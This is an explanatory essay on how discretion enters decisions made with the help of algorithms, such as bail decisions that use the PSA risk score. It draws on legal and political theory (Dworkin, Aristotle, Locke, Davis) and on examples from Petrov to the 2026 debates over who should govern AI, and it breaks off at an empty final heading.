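# Human discretion and structured accountability in high-stakes decisions made with AI

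## Discretion and where it enters a decision made with AI

Courts, public agencies, hospitals, armies and companies use computer systems to help them make decisions about individuals, such as who waits for trial in jail, who receives a benefit and whom a doctor treats first. Some of these systems are recent AI models, but many are simple statistical formulas of a kind that has existed for decades. In most of these settings, a person makes the final decision. Lawyers and political scientists call that person's room to choose *discretion*, and they were debating how much of it officials should have long before offices had computers. An official with too little discretion cannot help someone whose case the rules don't cover, while too much makes the outcome depend on which official handles the case. AI systems reopen the debate because they change who makes the choices and what those choices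 are about. Whether a decision that rests on personal judgement can count as governance depends a good deal on where in the process that judgement enters.

### A judge, a score and a suggestion

A judge in an American county has to decide whether a man arrested for burglary last night will await trial at home, at home under conditions such as regular meetings with an officer, or in jail. The law presumes him innocent. Besides the police report and the arguments of two lawyers, the judge has scores from the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), one of the best-known formulas in American courts. According to the website of the *PSA Scoring App*, the PSA rates the chance that a defendant will miss a court date, and the chance that police will arrest him again before trial, each on a scale from 1 to 6. It may also flag an elevated chance of arrest for a violent crime. The county has drawn up a table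 that converts the scores into a suggestion, such as release with a monthly phone call.

That suggestion is a *recommendation*, meaning any output of an AI system or simpler algorithm (a score, a label, a proposed action) that goes to a person who decides. If the judge jails the man anyway, or sends him home without the phone call, she *overrides* it. Policymakers call her a *human in the loop* because the output takes effect only through her. Fresno County's *Using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* describes a judge who considers all relevant information, including the PSA's estimate. California Courts (2024), in guidance on a similar tool, likewise lets the judge weigh the score together with other information, so on this account the decision is hers.

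By the time the sheet reaches her desk, though, other people have settled a good deal.

Discretion enters when someone chooses which outcome a risk assessment tool will predict. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on such tools, lists rearrest, failure to appear in court and new conviction as the outcomes of interest. These are not interchangeable. A man who misses a hearing because he cannot get off work may be no danger to anyone, and rearrest is partly a record of what police officers do. Lipsky (1980) pointed out in *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, a study of officials who deal directly with the public, that officers cannot make an arrest for every infraction they see, so they have to choose. A formula fitted to arrest records carries some of those choices into the prediction the judge receives.

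Designers also exercise discretion when they build a tool's formula. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that the PSA uses nine factors, and that its designers appear to have estimated the weights with a regression and then rounded them to whole numbers to make scoring easier. The company behind COMPAS, another prominent tool, publishes little about how it calculates scores. County officials then exercise discretion when they decide whether to adopt a tool. Bernalillo County in New Mexico adopted the PSA for felony cases in June 2017 to give judges additional information, according to the UNM Institute for Social Research's *Bernalillo County Public Safety Assessment Review*.

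A local policy team writes the table, as described in the *Guide to the Release Condition Matrix* from APPR, an initiative that supports courts in using the PSA. Different teams come to different answers. The City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model* has five risk levels, and a defendant who scores 3 for missing court cannot be placed in the lowest, whatever his other score. The Superior Court of Calaveras County's *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* has three levels, and the same defendant stays in the lowest unless his new-arrest score is 5 or 6. The comparison is rough because the levels carry different conditions in the two places, but the defendant and the formula are the same. *Pretrial Decision-Making Matrices*, a study of tables from 29 Indiana counties, found that the tables gave more weight to the current charge than to the risk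 assessment. A county can therefore adopt a risk tool and, through its own table, still decide mostly by the charge. The study estimated that, at the rates at which judges typically follow such tables, the assessments probably explain between 20 and 36 per cent of the variation in decisions.

People choose even the range of possible recommendations. APPR's *Responsible Use of the PSA* holds that the table should not include a recommendation to detain, because jail before trial takes away so much liberty that a court may impose it only with robust due process.

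### Three kinds of freedom

Discretion is room to choose among several permitted outcomes by one's own judgement. But the word is ambiguous, and the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished three things people may mean by it during a dispute with fellow legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart in the 1960s.

An official may have discretion because nobody can apply the standard mechanically. Dworkin's example is a sergeant ordered to take his five most experienced men on patrol. The order binds him, but he has to judge who they are. In MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes, this is the "weak" sense of discretion, the use of judgement. An official may also have discretion because nobody will review the decision. A baseball umpire, for example, has the final say on whether the ball or the runner reached second base first, though the rules still bind him. Or an official may have discretion because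 no standard dictates the answer, as when the sergeant is ordered to pick any five men he likes. Others can still criticise his choice as stupid or spiteful, but they cannot say that he disobeyed.

Dworkin and Hart disagreed about which kind of discretion a judge has when no clear rule settles a case. Dworkin thought general principles of law are part of the law, so a judge who appeals to them is still bound by it and only has to use her judgement in following them. If the principles lie outside the law, she is going beyond it and choosing freely.

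The bail judge needs judgement. She also has the final say for tonight, though perhaps not for long if a higher court can hear the case. She is not free from standards, since no statute lets her jail people for annoying her. A judge who defends an override by saying "that was within my discretion" may mean any of these three things, and it is easy to slide from "this took judgement" to "I answer to nobody". The people who wrote the county's table may have the most freedom of anyone involved, because often no law told them where to draw the line between two risk levels.

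### Rules, standards and the people at the counter

How much judgement an official needs depends on how legislators wrote the law. A *rule* ties a definite consequence to a definite fact, while a *standard* names the considerations that matter and leaves someone to weigh them. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes a trade-off between the consistency and predictability of rules and the flexibility and attention to the particular case that standards bring.

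In 1990, Dutch speeding law replaced case-by-case discretion with fixed fines. Before then, according to *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002), a police officer, a prosecutor and, if necessary, a judge each considered whether the driver had a reason for speeding and had put anyone in danger. The prosecutor could lower the fine if the driver showed convincingly that a traffic sign was missing. Under the new system, a camera records the number plate, and driving 15 kilometres an hour over the limit costs a fixed sum whatever the circumstances. The law no longer allows a reduction for a missing sign.

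Lipsky studied the large class of officials he called street-level bureaucrats, including teachers, police officers, welfare workers and lower-court judges. The public wants them to treat everyone alike but also to respond to the person in front of them. A teacher, for example, is expected to notice what is unusual about each child in a class of thirty. Lipsky argued that these workers make policy as well as carry it out, because how they handle such demands, case after case, adds up to the policy that citizens experience in practice.

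He gave several reasons why the workers' discretion survives attempts to abolish it. Some of their work is too complicated to script; no police officer can carry instructions for every hostile encounter. Some of it requires responding to individual circumstances, which is why people who want uniform sentences also want courts to consider an offender's situation. Discretion also supports the workers' self-respect and their clients' belief that the workers can help them. Adding rules does not necessarily reduce discretion. Welfare regulations in his day were so bulky, and changed so often, that staff could apply them only selectively.

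His best case is from Boston. In December 1968 the city's housing authority, under federal pressure to racially integrate its projects, adopted a rule meant to take choice away from staff. Applicants would get offers only in the three projects with the highest vacancy rates, and anyone who refused them went to the bottom of the list. Staff who disliked the rule told favoured applicants how to qualify as emergencies. Files went missing, and workers could help an applicant by finding hers. Managers of individual projects failed to report vacancies to the central office. The plan failed, and staff continued to use their discretion in ways that were harder to see.

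### From the counter to the design office

Under paper rules, front-line staff could still use discretion, for example by losing a file out of sympathy. Bovens and Zouridis, two Dutch scholars of public administration, argued that automation takes this discretion away from front-line staff, which paper rules had failed to do, and that much of it moves to the people who design the system.

Bovens and Zouridis use the Dutch student grant as their main example. Officials once decided, student by student, who was gifted enough and poor enough to receive one. They often knew the students and telephoned to ask how they were getting on. They also gave women less, reasoning that women could sew their own clothes, and one head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that he could pay for his own education. Computers came in during the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print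 letters. But automating one step meant standardising the steps before it, and by the early 1980s officials could do little except accept or reject the decision the computer proposed. In practice they accepted it. After a new law in 1986, the staff's job was to process forms, and a person looked at a case only if the student objected. By the late 1990s students were increasingly entering the data themselves. Bovens and Zouridis call the three stages street-level, screen-level and system-level bureaucracy.

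In the last stage nobody handles individual cases, but someone still has to turn the statute into software. The designers decide, once and for everybody, which definition of income applies and what a vague term means when a program has to return yes or no. Those who programmed the Student Finance Act interpreted its provisions on travel expenses in a way that the administrative court later rejected.

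The claim covers agencies that process thousands of routine cases and expressly excludes judges. *Automated Discretion*, an update by Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020), still made no claims about courts. Within those agencies, automation went far. In 2014 a computer made 77 per cent of Dutch decisions on child benefit applications, and it decided about 90 per cent of some 11 million annual tax returns. But some of the later research that *Automated Discretion* reviews does not fit a clean transfer of power. Inspectors with new software found ways to protect their discretion, and one study concluded that discretion at the operational level had become hidden instead of moving elsewhere, which seems similar to what happened in Boston.

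The bail judge belongs somewhere near the middle stage, because she receives a proposed decision and can refuse it. She has far more standing than a grants clerk in 1982, and two lawyers in the room can tell her what the form leaves out. However, Bovens and Zouridis cite research on Dutch agencies in which most errors occurred where the software only partly supported the decision, because civil servants relied on it too heavily. Psychologists call this *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated output when other available evidence should lead to a different decision. Bovens and Zouridis infer that the screen-level office, where human and machine share the work, may be the worst of their three arrangements.

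A more recent version of the argument concerns AI systems that run continuously, such as those that retime traffic signals or move resources around a city. Santoro (2026) argues in *Where is Accountability When Governments Deploy AI?* that officials who review such a system's outputs do so too late, because its designers have already decided how it trades one goal against another. His main example is a hypothetical city, so it shows how discretion could shift to designers but not how often it does. Bail hearings, unlike the work of these systems, are separate events, but designers of the AI tools used in them also choose trade-offs in advance, and simple arithmetic shows how large the effect of that choice is.

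### Moving the threshold

Suppose a county disregards APPR's advice and has its tool recommend jail for anyone whose predicted chance of rearrest is above a threshold. Ten people come before the court. Their predicted chances, all invented, are 8, 12, 18, 24, 31, 36, 44, 52, 61 and 74 per cent. Suppose also that the predictions are well calibrated, meaning that police rearrest about one in ten people with a predicted chance of 10 per cent. If all ten people go home, the county should expect 3.6 rearrests, which is the sum of the percentages.

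The table gives the result if the judge follows every recommendation.

| Threshold | People in jail | Expected rearrests among those at home | Expected number in jail who would not have been rearrested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 35% | 5 | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| 20% | 7 | 0.4 | 3.8 |

The formula and the defendants are the same in every row. Lowering the threshold from 50 to 20 per cent more than doubles the number of defendants in jail, and more than half of those jailed at the lower threshold would have stayed out of trouble.

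Choosing a row requires a judgment about how bad each kind of mistake is, as well as the numbers. Suppose *L* is the harm of releasing someone whom police then arrest again, and *W* is the harm of jailing someone who would have stayed out of trouble. For a defendant with chance *p* of rearrest, jail does less expected harm than release when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *W*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *W* / (*W* + *L*). A threshold of 50 per cent therefore implies that the two mistakes are equally bad, while a threshold of 20 per cent implies that a wrong release is four times as bad as a wrong detention. Whoever sets the threshold has taken a position on that ratio, perhaps without noticing. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi make the same point when they call the choice normative rather than empirical.

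The ratio is one way to express the *stakes* of the decision: the size, reach and reversibility of the harm a wrong decision can do. A man jailed for three weeks can lose his job, and he cannot get the time back. An assault by someone the court released cannot be undone for the victim either. The choice of target matters as much as the threshold. Had the county asked only about violent crime, all ten figures would be lower, perhaps between 1 and 9 per cent, and nobody would be jailed at a threshold of 20.

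When the judge overrides a recommendation, she changes the outcome for one person. The official who lowers the threshold from 50 to 20 per cent changes the recommendation for four in ten defendants from then on, or 2,000 a year in a county with 5,000 similar defendants. Judges may reject many of these recommendations, but they have to do so one case at a time and may not know that the threshold was changed.

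### What judgement brings in

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi offer a way to think about why we might keep the judge. The tool's prediction is a function of recorded facts, *f*(*X*), where *X* includes age, charge and earlier convictions. The judge's prediction, *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*), also depends on *U* and *ε*. *U* is facts about the case that never enter the tool's data, such as an expression of remorse or a gang tattoo, and *ε* is noise, such as the defendant's demeanour or the judge's fatigue.

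The case for discretion rests on *U*. Suppose the lawyer for the defendant at 36 per cent in the invented group tells the court that his client committed all his earlier offences with a cousin who has since moved to another state. The tool's form has no place to record this. If the threshold is 35, the tool recommends jail, and the judge has a decent reason to override it. The tools are inaccurate enough for such facts to matter. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite one systematic review of six pretrial instruments in which the standard measure of accuracy ranged from 0.64 to 0.73. Roughly, this means that, given one defendant who went on to fail and one who did not, the tool gives the higher score to the one who failed 64 to 73 times in a hundred, compared with 50 by chance. Discretion also matters in new kinds of cases because, as Green notes, an algorithm applies decision rules that people fixed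 in advance and cannot adapt them to situations nobody foresaw.

The case against discretion rests on *ε*, and on the fact that judges differ. Another judge might hear about the same cousin and still send the man to jail, so two people with the same record and the same story can be treated differently because of a courtroom assignment. Officials were also responding to the individual in front of them in the cases of the Dutch student with the car and the women who could supposedly sew. They considered facts that a form would have left out, and the public would have been better off if they had not. Green, who sees much value in discretion, concedes that it means relying on the judgement and morality of particular people, and that it risks biased or arbitrary treatment by unelected officials.

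A fixed rule can still be arbitrary. Bovens and Zouridis argue that a system can be arbitrary because it is too rigid to consider the circumstances of a case. For example, it might treat a driver who never saw the speed limit because the sign was missing like any other speeding driver. Treating like cases alike requires someone to decide which cases are alike. A system's designers decide this in advance, using the facts they thought to record, while a judge decides it when hearing the case, with more facts but less consistency.

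This is hard to settle in principle because *U* and *ε* both enter the decision through the judge's discretion. A county cannot tell its judges to use what they alone know and ignore what merely strikes them, because the two feel much the same. A judge can at least write down that the cousin moved to another state so that another person can check it, which she cannot do with a bad feeling about the man's face. If she has to give her reason to someone entitled to question it, she will find that difference harder to ignore.

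## Whether decisions that depend on particular people count as governance

A judge who has to explain an override to someone entitled to question it is in a different position from a judge who owes no explanation, even if both send the same man home. It is tempting to go further and say that a judge who answers to nobody is not governing at all. The argument for this has three premises and a conclusion:

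1. To govern is to use power under public norms that bind the office-holder and outlast him.
2. A decision depends on a particular person if another qualified holder of the post, given the same facts and norms, would decide otherwise, and nobody could demand reasons or reverse the result.
3. Norms do not bind such a decision.
4. So such a decision is not governance, however good the person who makes it.

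A norm here is any standard for what an official may or must do, such as a statute, a precedent or a published policy.

Suppose a county's bail judge jails fewer people than her colleagues do, and police rearrest fewer of those she releases. She never gives reasons, and no one can appeal her decisions. On this argument, the county lacks good governance of bail even though it has a good judge, because its results depend on her and will worsen when she retires.

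The conclusion follows if the premises are true. As worded, though, each of them runs into trouble.

### The best man or the best laws

Aristotle, in the fourth century BC, asked whether the best man or the best laws should rule. Supporters of kingship argued that laws give only general rules, and that it is absurd for a doctor to treat patients out of a book. Aristotle presented the counterargument that a doctor, who is paid for curing the patient, has no motive to depart from good medicine, whereas officials do many things out of spite or favouritism. A patient who suspected that his enemies had bribed the doctor would prefer to be treated out of a book.

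Aristotle's support for the rule of law over the rule of men was qualified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Rule of Law* (2016) notes that his preference depended on the kind of law and the kind of regime. His argument for law applies to people who are roughly equal, and he allowed that if one man far surpassed everyone else in virtue, the others should obey him.

Aristotle also thought that laws need correcting. In *Of equity*, a chapter of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he explains that legislators have to write general rules even where no general rule is always right, so they lay down what holds in most cases, knowing that it will fail in some. When it fails, an official should decide as the legislator would have done if present. Aristotle calls this *epieikeia*, usually translated as equity, and compares it to the leaden ruler that masons on Lesbos used, which bent to fit each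 stone. The Dutch prosecutor who lowered a speeding fine because the sign was missing was practising equity in this sense, until the law of 1990 stopped him. Equity lets an official depart from the text, but she has to work out what the legislator would have wanted, and another official can check her answer.

In 1689, John Locke worried about "extemporary Arbitrary Decrees". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, "arbitrary" here meant that the ruler improvised, so his subjects could not know what to rely on. Even a kind ruler can be arbitrary in this sense. Locke accepted that a ruler must sometimes act for the public good without the law's direction, and even against it. But he repeated a saying that the reigns of good princes are the most dangerous to their people's liberties, because worse successors cite them as precedent for claiming the same latitude. That is probably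 the best reason anyone has given for the words "however good the person" in the fourth step.

James Madison, defending the proposed American constitution in the *Federalist Papers*, argued that a constitution has to work with ordinary statesmen because "enlightened statesmen will not always be at the helm". He proposed dividing power among people with a motive to resist each other. He thought it was tyranny for one person or group to hold legislative, executive and judicial power, even if voters had elected them.

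In 1885, the English jurist A. V. Dicey emphasized that officials should answer to the same courts as everyone else. He held that "no man is above the law", and that nobody should suffer in body or goods except for a breach of law established before the ordinary courts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that officials are not in the position of ordinary citizens, because they need extra powers and extra restrictions to match.

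The economist Friedrich Hayek went furthest, arguing in 1944 that wartime powers to direct a whole society must not continue into peacetime. He wanted "rules fixed and announced before-hand" to bind government in all it does, so that people could foresee how officials would use force and plan around it. He later added that people who follow a general rule are hardly subject to another person's will, because whoever wrote the rule does not know they exist. A bail judge knows whose case she is deciding, so her discretion is suspect by Hayek's early standard.

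A remedy for one of these complaints can leave another unresolved. If the superb judge published her habits ("I always release first offenders"), defendants could predict her decisions, which would partly satisfy Locke and Hayek. But she would still answer to no court, and her successor could have other habits.

### Kings and founders

Ordinary speech counts against the first premise. Nobody thinks it is a mistake to say that Louis XIV governed France. Aristotle listed absolute kingship among the forms of government and compared it to running a household. Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, wanted a sovereign who would publish common rules so that everyone knew what belonged to whom, but he thought that binding the sovereign to those rules would undermine peace. Some theorists call this *rule by law*, in contrast to the rule of law. Hobbes's subjects benefit from knowing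 which rules officials will apply to them, but they cannot use those rules against the sovereign.

Founders are a harder case. When Solon gave Athens new laws in the early sixth century BC, he had unusually wide discretion, and another man in his place would surely have written different ones. Even so, writing them seems to count as governing. But the laws also applied to whoever held office next, and Solon tried to remove himself from the arrangement. According to Herodotus, he left the city for ten years so that nobody could press him to repeal them.

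A defender of the argument can reply that *governance* often has a narrower meaning. A hospital that announces it has governance for its AI tools is telling patients both that somebody is in charge of the tools and that their treatment will not depend on who is on shift. On this reading, the first premise sets a standard that monarchs can fail to meet while still governing. The conclusion also weakens to the claim that the superb judge governs but lacks something people may reasonably expect from those who govern them. The definition of the word cannot settle whether they are right to expect it, but Locke and Madison offer reasons.

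### Judges who disagree

The second premise concerns decisions that would come out differently if someone else made them, which are common in courts. Heller's *Impersonal Rules vs Discretion and Kadi Justice* quotes an account by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein of how enthusiasm for judicial discretion in the United States began to collapse in the 1970s because of evidence of *noise*, their term for differences between decisions that ought to be the same. In 1973 the judge Marvin Frankel called on Congress to end the resulting cruelties and asked for impersonal rules that would bind judges as well as everyone else.

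Decisions depend to varying degrees on who makes them. Suppose that on a large bench of judges a share *s* would release a certain defendant and the rest would jail him. If two judges drawn at random hear the case separately, the chance that they disagree is 2*s*(1 − *s*). The obvious remedy is to have more than one judge decide. If panels of three vote by majority, and the members do not persuade one another, the chance that a panel releases him is *p* = *s*³ + 3*s*²(1 − *s*), and the chance that two panels disagree is 2*p*(1 − *p*).

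| Share of judges who would release him | Chance that two judges disagree | Chance that two panels of three disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 48% | 46% |
| 75% | 38% | 26% |
| 90% | 18% | 5% |

A panel removes most of the luck when nearly all judges agree, because it outvotes the odd one out, but hardly any when the bench is split 60 to 40. Aristotle thought that a crowd, like a large body of water, is harder to corrupt than one man. The American legal scholar Kenneth Culp Davis thought a jury of twelve better than a jury of one because the members check each other's weaknesses and emotions. That may be true when jurors talk to each other, which the arithmetic doesn't account for. But the sociologist Reiss (1970), reviewing Davis's *Discretionary Justice* in the *Michigan Law Review*, knew of no research that confirmed it.

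In a hard case, another qualified judge would quite often decide differently. If that were enough to disqualify a decision as governance, courts would hardly govern at all. Any objection must therefore depend on whether the decision can be questioned and reviewed. A defendant in an ordinary court can usually ask for the reasons, and a higher court can usually hear his complaint.

This defends the courts only in part. A higher court that asks whether a decision was reasonable, rather than what it would have done itself, may uphold both a judge who released one man and a judge who jailed another whose case was the same. Such review removes extreme decisions but leaves the disagreement over less extreme ones. Some respected professions are also closed to outsiders' questions. Reiss pointed out that a profession is defined by judgement that ordinarily only peers may review, and that a teacher's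 bad judgement can do a child more lasting harm than a blow from a policeman.

### Unreviewed is not the same as unbound

The third premise fails most clearly, because a person can be subject to a norm even when nobody can hold them to it. In Dworkin's example, a baseball umpire who calls a safe runner out has made a mistake by a standard that applies to him, even though nobody can correct the call.

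The Canadian case of *Roncarelli v. Duplessis* is a higher-stakes example of the same point. Frank Roncarelli owned a restaurant in Montreal and posted bail for several hundred fellow Jehovah's Witnesses, whom police had arrested for handing out religious literature. In 1946 the premier of Quebec, Maurice Duplessis, had the province's liquor commission cancel Roncarelli's liquor licence. The statute let the commission cancel a licence at its discretion and listed no grounds, but in 1959 the Supreme Court of Canada still found against Duplessis. Justice Ivan Rand reasoned that no statute gives an official discretion to act for purposes irrelevant to the statute's aims, and punishing a man for posting bail had nothing to do with the sale of alcohol. In *Legality as Reason*, Walters describes the case as the moment the rule of law became a meaningful part of how Canadian judges and lawyers talk.

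Wendel (2019) goes further than Rand, arguing that the value of legality guides discretion even where the written law sets no rule. Wendel uses "legality" to mean a political ideal that guards against abuse of power and expresses mutual respect between citizens and those who govern them. The American president's power to pardon is a severe test of this argument, because the president owes nobody reasons for a pardon and courts will not ordinarily undo one. If Wendel is right, a president who pardons a friend in return for silence has still violated a norm. Most people's reaction to such a pardon suggests that they agree, since it would make no sense to call it an abuse if no standard applied.

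In *Discretionary Justice* (1969), Davis proposed cutting officials' unnecessary discretion and confining, structuring and checking the rest. He wrote about agencies that lawyers had neglected, such as the police, prosecutors and parole boards. Remington (1969), reviewing the book, concluded from it that police make more discretionary decisions in individual cases than any other class of administrators, and that formal hearings and court review are mostly irrelevant to these decisions. Davis thought it "extravagant" to say that the rule of law leaves no place for such discretion, because modern government cannot do without it and it allows officials to do justice to individuals.

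A legislature might *confine* the bail judge's discretion by forbidding jail before trial on minor charges. The court might *structure* it by publishing the considerations she should weigh and having her state which of them decided the case. A senior judge might *check* it by reading a sample of her decisions, or a higher court might do so when a defendant complains. She still has to judge whether the defendant will return to court, but she does so within a public limit and for reasons that other people can read.

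Davis's reply bears mostly on the second premise, although people often cite it against the third. A decision that somebody can question and reverse does not depend on a particular person in the sense the argument defines, so the third premise does not apply to it. Davis shows that an agency can exempt many of its decisions from the argument by making them open to question and reversal. Rundle gives procedural fairness a similar role in *Administrative discretion and governing relationships*. On this view, the procedures an official has to follow towards the person affected, such as giving that person a chance to be heard, can bring the official's free choice within the rule of law.

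There are serious doubts about how well this works in practice. Davis said the goal was the "optimum degree" of control for each power in each set of circumstances, but Reiss complained that he never explained how to find it. Reiss also found no before-and-after studies in the book, so readers could not tell whether agencies that adopted such controls had become fairer. He thought openness was probably the most important control and the easiest to subvert, as when a judge conducts the real business of an open court in private chambers. He also suspected that rules create discretion of their own, as happened with the housing rule in Lipsky's Boston. These objections concern effectiveness and don't refute Davis's principle that an official can have a real choice and still be under norms that other people enforce.

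The third premise therefore needs to be revised. Norms may well bind a decision that nobody can question, but the people who live with the decision cannot count on that. The conclusion also changes. An unreviewable decision may comply with every norm, as the superb judge's decisions perhaps do, but the arrangement falls short because it would have given a careless or vindictive judge the same freedom.

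### Personal rule, bounded discretion and mechanical rule

The word "discretion" tends to be used for three different arrangements. They differ in whether the outcome depends on who holds the post and whether anyone is entitled to demand reasons for it or reverse it.

| Arrangement | Does the outcome vary with the office-holder? | Is anyone entitled to demand reasons or reverse it? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
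| Personal rule | Yes | No | The superb judge who explains nothing |
| Bounded discretion | Yes, within public limits | Yes | A bail judge who gives reasons and faces appeal |
| Mechanical rule | No | Sometimes | The Dutch speed camera and its fixed fine |

Under *personal rule*, decisions depend on who holds the post, and nobody is entitled to demand reasons for them or reverse them. Under *bounded discretion*, an official uses judgement within public limits and must give reasons, and the decision can be reviewed. Under a *mechanical rule*, which is published, the recorded facts determine the outcome, whoever applies the rule.

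Remington describes Davis's scheme as a scale from the rule of law to total discretion. Such a scale measures how much choice officials have, but not whether they must defend how they use it, which is the difference between bounded discretion and personal rule. Two judges with equally wide discretion would sit at the same point on the scale, even if only one had to defend each use of it. The amount of choice can even be misleading. A clerk who may only accept or reject a form has very little choice, but applicants live under her personal rule if she can reject it for any reason and nobody will review the rejection.

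A mechanical rule removes personal discretion only from the step where it applies. If judges had to follow a risk tool, they would have no discretion at the hearing. But if the county official who sets the tool's threshold could change it without publishing or explaining the change, defendants would still be subject to one person's unreviewable choice, and they would be less likely to know about it than if a judge had made it in open court.

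Real offices mix the three. The same judge may apply a mechanical rule to a parking offence, exercise bounded discretion over bail, and decide, with no possibility of review, how sharply to speak to a lawyer.

### Petrov and the satellite warning

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker south of Moscow that received signals from Soviet early-warning satellites. The computer reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm, though he had no proof. In later interviews he said that he expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, that he did not trust the new satellite system, and that ground radar had picked up nothing. He also mentioned a gut feeling, and put the odds that the attack was real at about even. He was right that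 it was a false alarm, as the satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight on high clouds for missile launches.

Petrov believed that another officer in his place would have raised the alarm. If he was right, the decision depended on him. His superiors were entitled to ask for his reasons, and they questioned him afterwards and reprimanded him for not keeping his log. But nobody was in a position to check his judgement while he was making the decision, and a later inquiry could not have undone a mistake that had already started a war.

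One good outcome shows little about the arrangement that produced it, although people tell Petrov's story as an argument for keeping humans in the loop. Suppose an early-warning post has a fixed probability of handling a false alarm correctly. Even if that probability is only 5 per cent, the post will sometimes produce a success like Petrov's. By the usual 95 per cent standard, a single success rules out only arrangements that fail more than nineteen times in twenty. The evidence is weaker still, since the story is famous because it ended well.

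A false alarm also can't show whether an officer would recognize a real attack. One who dismissed every warning out of laziness would have made the same correct report that night. It is also uncertain how close the world came to war, because Petrov's report was not an order to launch. Generals and political leaders would still have had to make that decision, and some of them might also have doubted a warning of only five missiles.

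A mechanical rule that passed every satellite warning up the chain as a real attack would have given the wrong answer in this case. That is a good reason to have a person there who is free to doubt the warning. But if Petrov was right that his colleagues would have acted differently, the Soviet military deserves no credit for his being the one on duty.

An institution could also have recorded most of what Petrov knew. A commander could have written into the next officer's instructions that a first strike was unlikely to involve only five missiles, or that a satellite warning counts as unconfirmed until radar confirms it. Waiting for radar would delay the decision, because radar detects a missile later than a satellite does. But a less sceptical officer would then have had the same grounds for doubt as Petrov, apart from his gut feeling, which no one else could have used.

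### Relying on people to govern AI

On 14 September 2026 Donald Trump wrote that the only control or "guardrails" AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", which he said the country already had. Scribner (2026), in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only "guardrail" AI needs*, described the post as rejecting growing calls for regulation and a slower pace, some of them from the heads of AI companies. Taken literally, the post makes control of AI depend entirely on the president's personal qualities.

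According to Scripps News' *Trump downplays need for AI guardrails as industry leaders call for regulation*, Trump also said that the federal government already has "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies, and that more restrictions could cause the country to lose its lead over China. Such powers are bounded discretion, whoever the president is, if statutes define them and courts can review their use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces an older case for trusting a decisive executive from Carl Schmitt, a German jurist of the 1920s, to the American law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule. They argue that in a crisis somebody's will has to prevail, and there is little time for long deliberation. If dangerous AI capabilities appear within weeks, a president can act faster than Congress.

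Relying on a president's good judgement raises a difficulty that Madison identified. The constitution guarantees that there will be another president, but not that the person will be strong or intelligent. A safeguard that consists of one person's good judgement disappears when that person leaves, and anyone who thinks the current president lacks such judgement must think there is no safeguard now. A president can act quickly without this arrangement if rules for emergencies are set in advance, an option the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes and traces to Machiavelli's analysis of the Roman dictator. The president would then have wide powers when they are needed, on conditions that others can check. The risk is that the looser emergency standard spreads to ordinary times.

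Others took the opposite position around the same time, though not always in reply to Trump. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had written the night before that competitive pressure on American companies never justifies recklessness. EURweb's *Trump Says He's the AI Guardrail* reports that Kamala Harris called for new legislation, a federal oversight body and an international agreement, and that Barack Obama wanted concrete laws. These measures would outlast any one president, which would solve the problem of succession, but the laws might still be bad.

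Even without a strong president, some individuals would still exercise a form of personal rule over AI. In Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026), the former regulators Tom Wheeler and Bill Baer complain that decisions about AI rest with a handful of people who answer mainly to themselves and their shareholders. This is not personal rule in the full sense, because shareholders and boards can demand reasons, but they do not represent the people whom the systems affect. Even a clear right to remove an executive may not hold in practice. OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he was back within days. Wheeler and Baer want an expert federal agency with enforceable rules.

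Another position resembles Trump's in relying on particular people. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment*, which gives its author's view, not the Forum's, argues that companies spend too much on models and too little on experienced people. Its example is Diana, a senior bank manager in Kuala Lumpur who questions and corrects the bank's lending model. Regulators hold her responsible for the model's mistakes, so she is exercising bounded discretion, and the bank is better off with her than with someone who just signs off on the model's decisions. But the article also praises her as the person the bank cannot lose. Depending on her this much is a defect in governance, because it means the bank has not written down what she looks for or trained anyone to replace her.

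The article's best evidence also counts against the idea that particular individuals are indispensable. It cites a study of more than 32,000 scans in which radiologists overrode an AI tool in about 2 per cent of cases (roughly 640) and were right nearly nine times in ten. This supports having trained radiologists review the tool's output, whichever of them is on duty. The article concedes that seniority does not protect anyone from automation bias.

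FedScoop's *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance*, an opinion piece about American federal agencies, argues that a reviewer can satisfy a human-in-the-loop requirement on paper while lacking the information, expertise, time or support to challenge the system. It places the start of governance earlier, with procurement, audit, and a named official who has the power to suspend the system. The piece offers no cases, but its reasoning is sound and applies to people with plenty of authority as well as to those with none. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the phrase "human in the loop" is still reassuring because we tend to picture that human as an ideal judge who is impartial, rational and answerable for what she does. A real judge has those qualities partly because lawyers argue in front of her, she has to leave a record, and there is a court above her. An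 agency that hires a reviewer and supplies none of these leaves out the structure that helps produce those qualities.

FedScoop's piece concludes that governance describes who remains in charge. The superb judge meets that definition, but so does an absolute monarch such as Louis XIV. Wheeler and Baer ask a harder question in their subtitle, which is who is in charge of those in charge. An appeal court might oversee the bail judge, while the official who sets her county's threshold might not answer to anyone.

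## What human overrides add to an algorithm's recommendation

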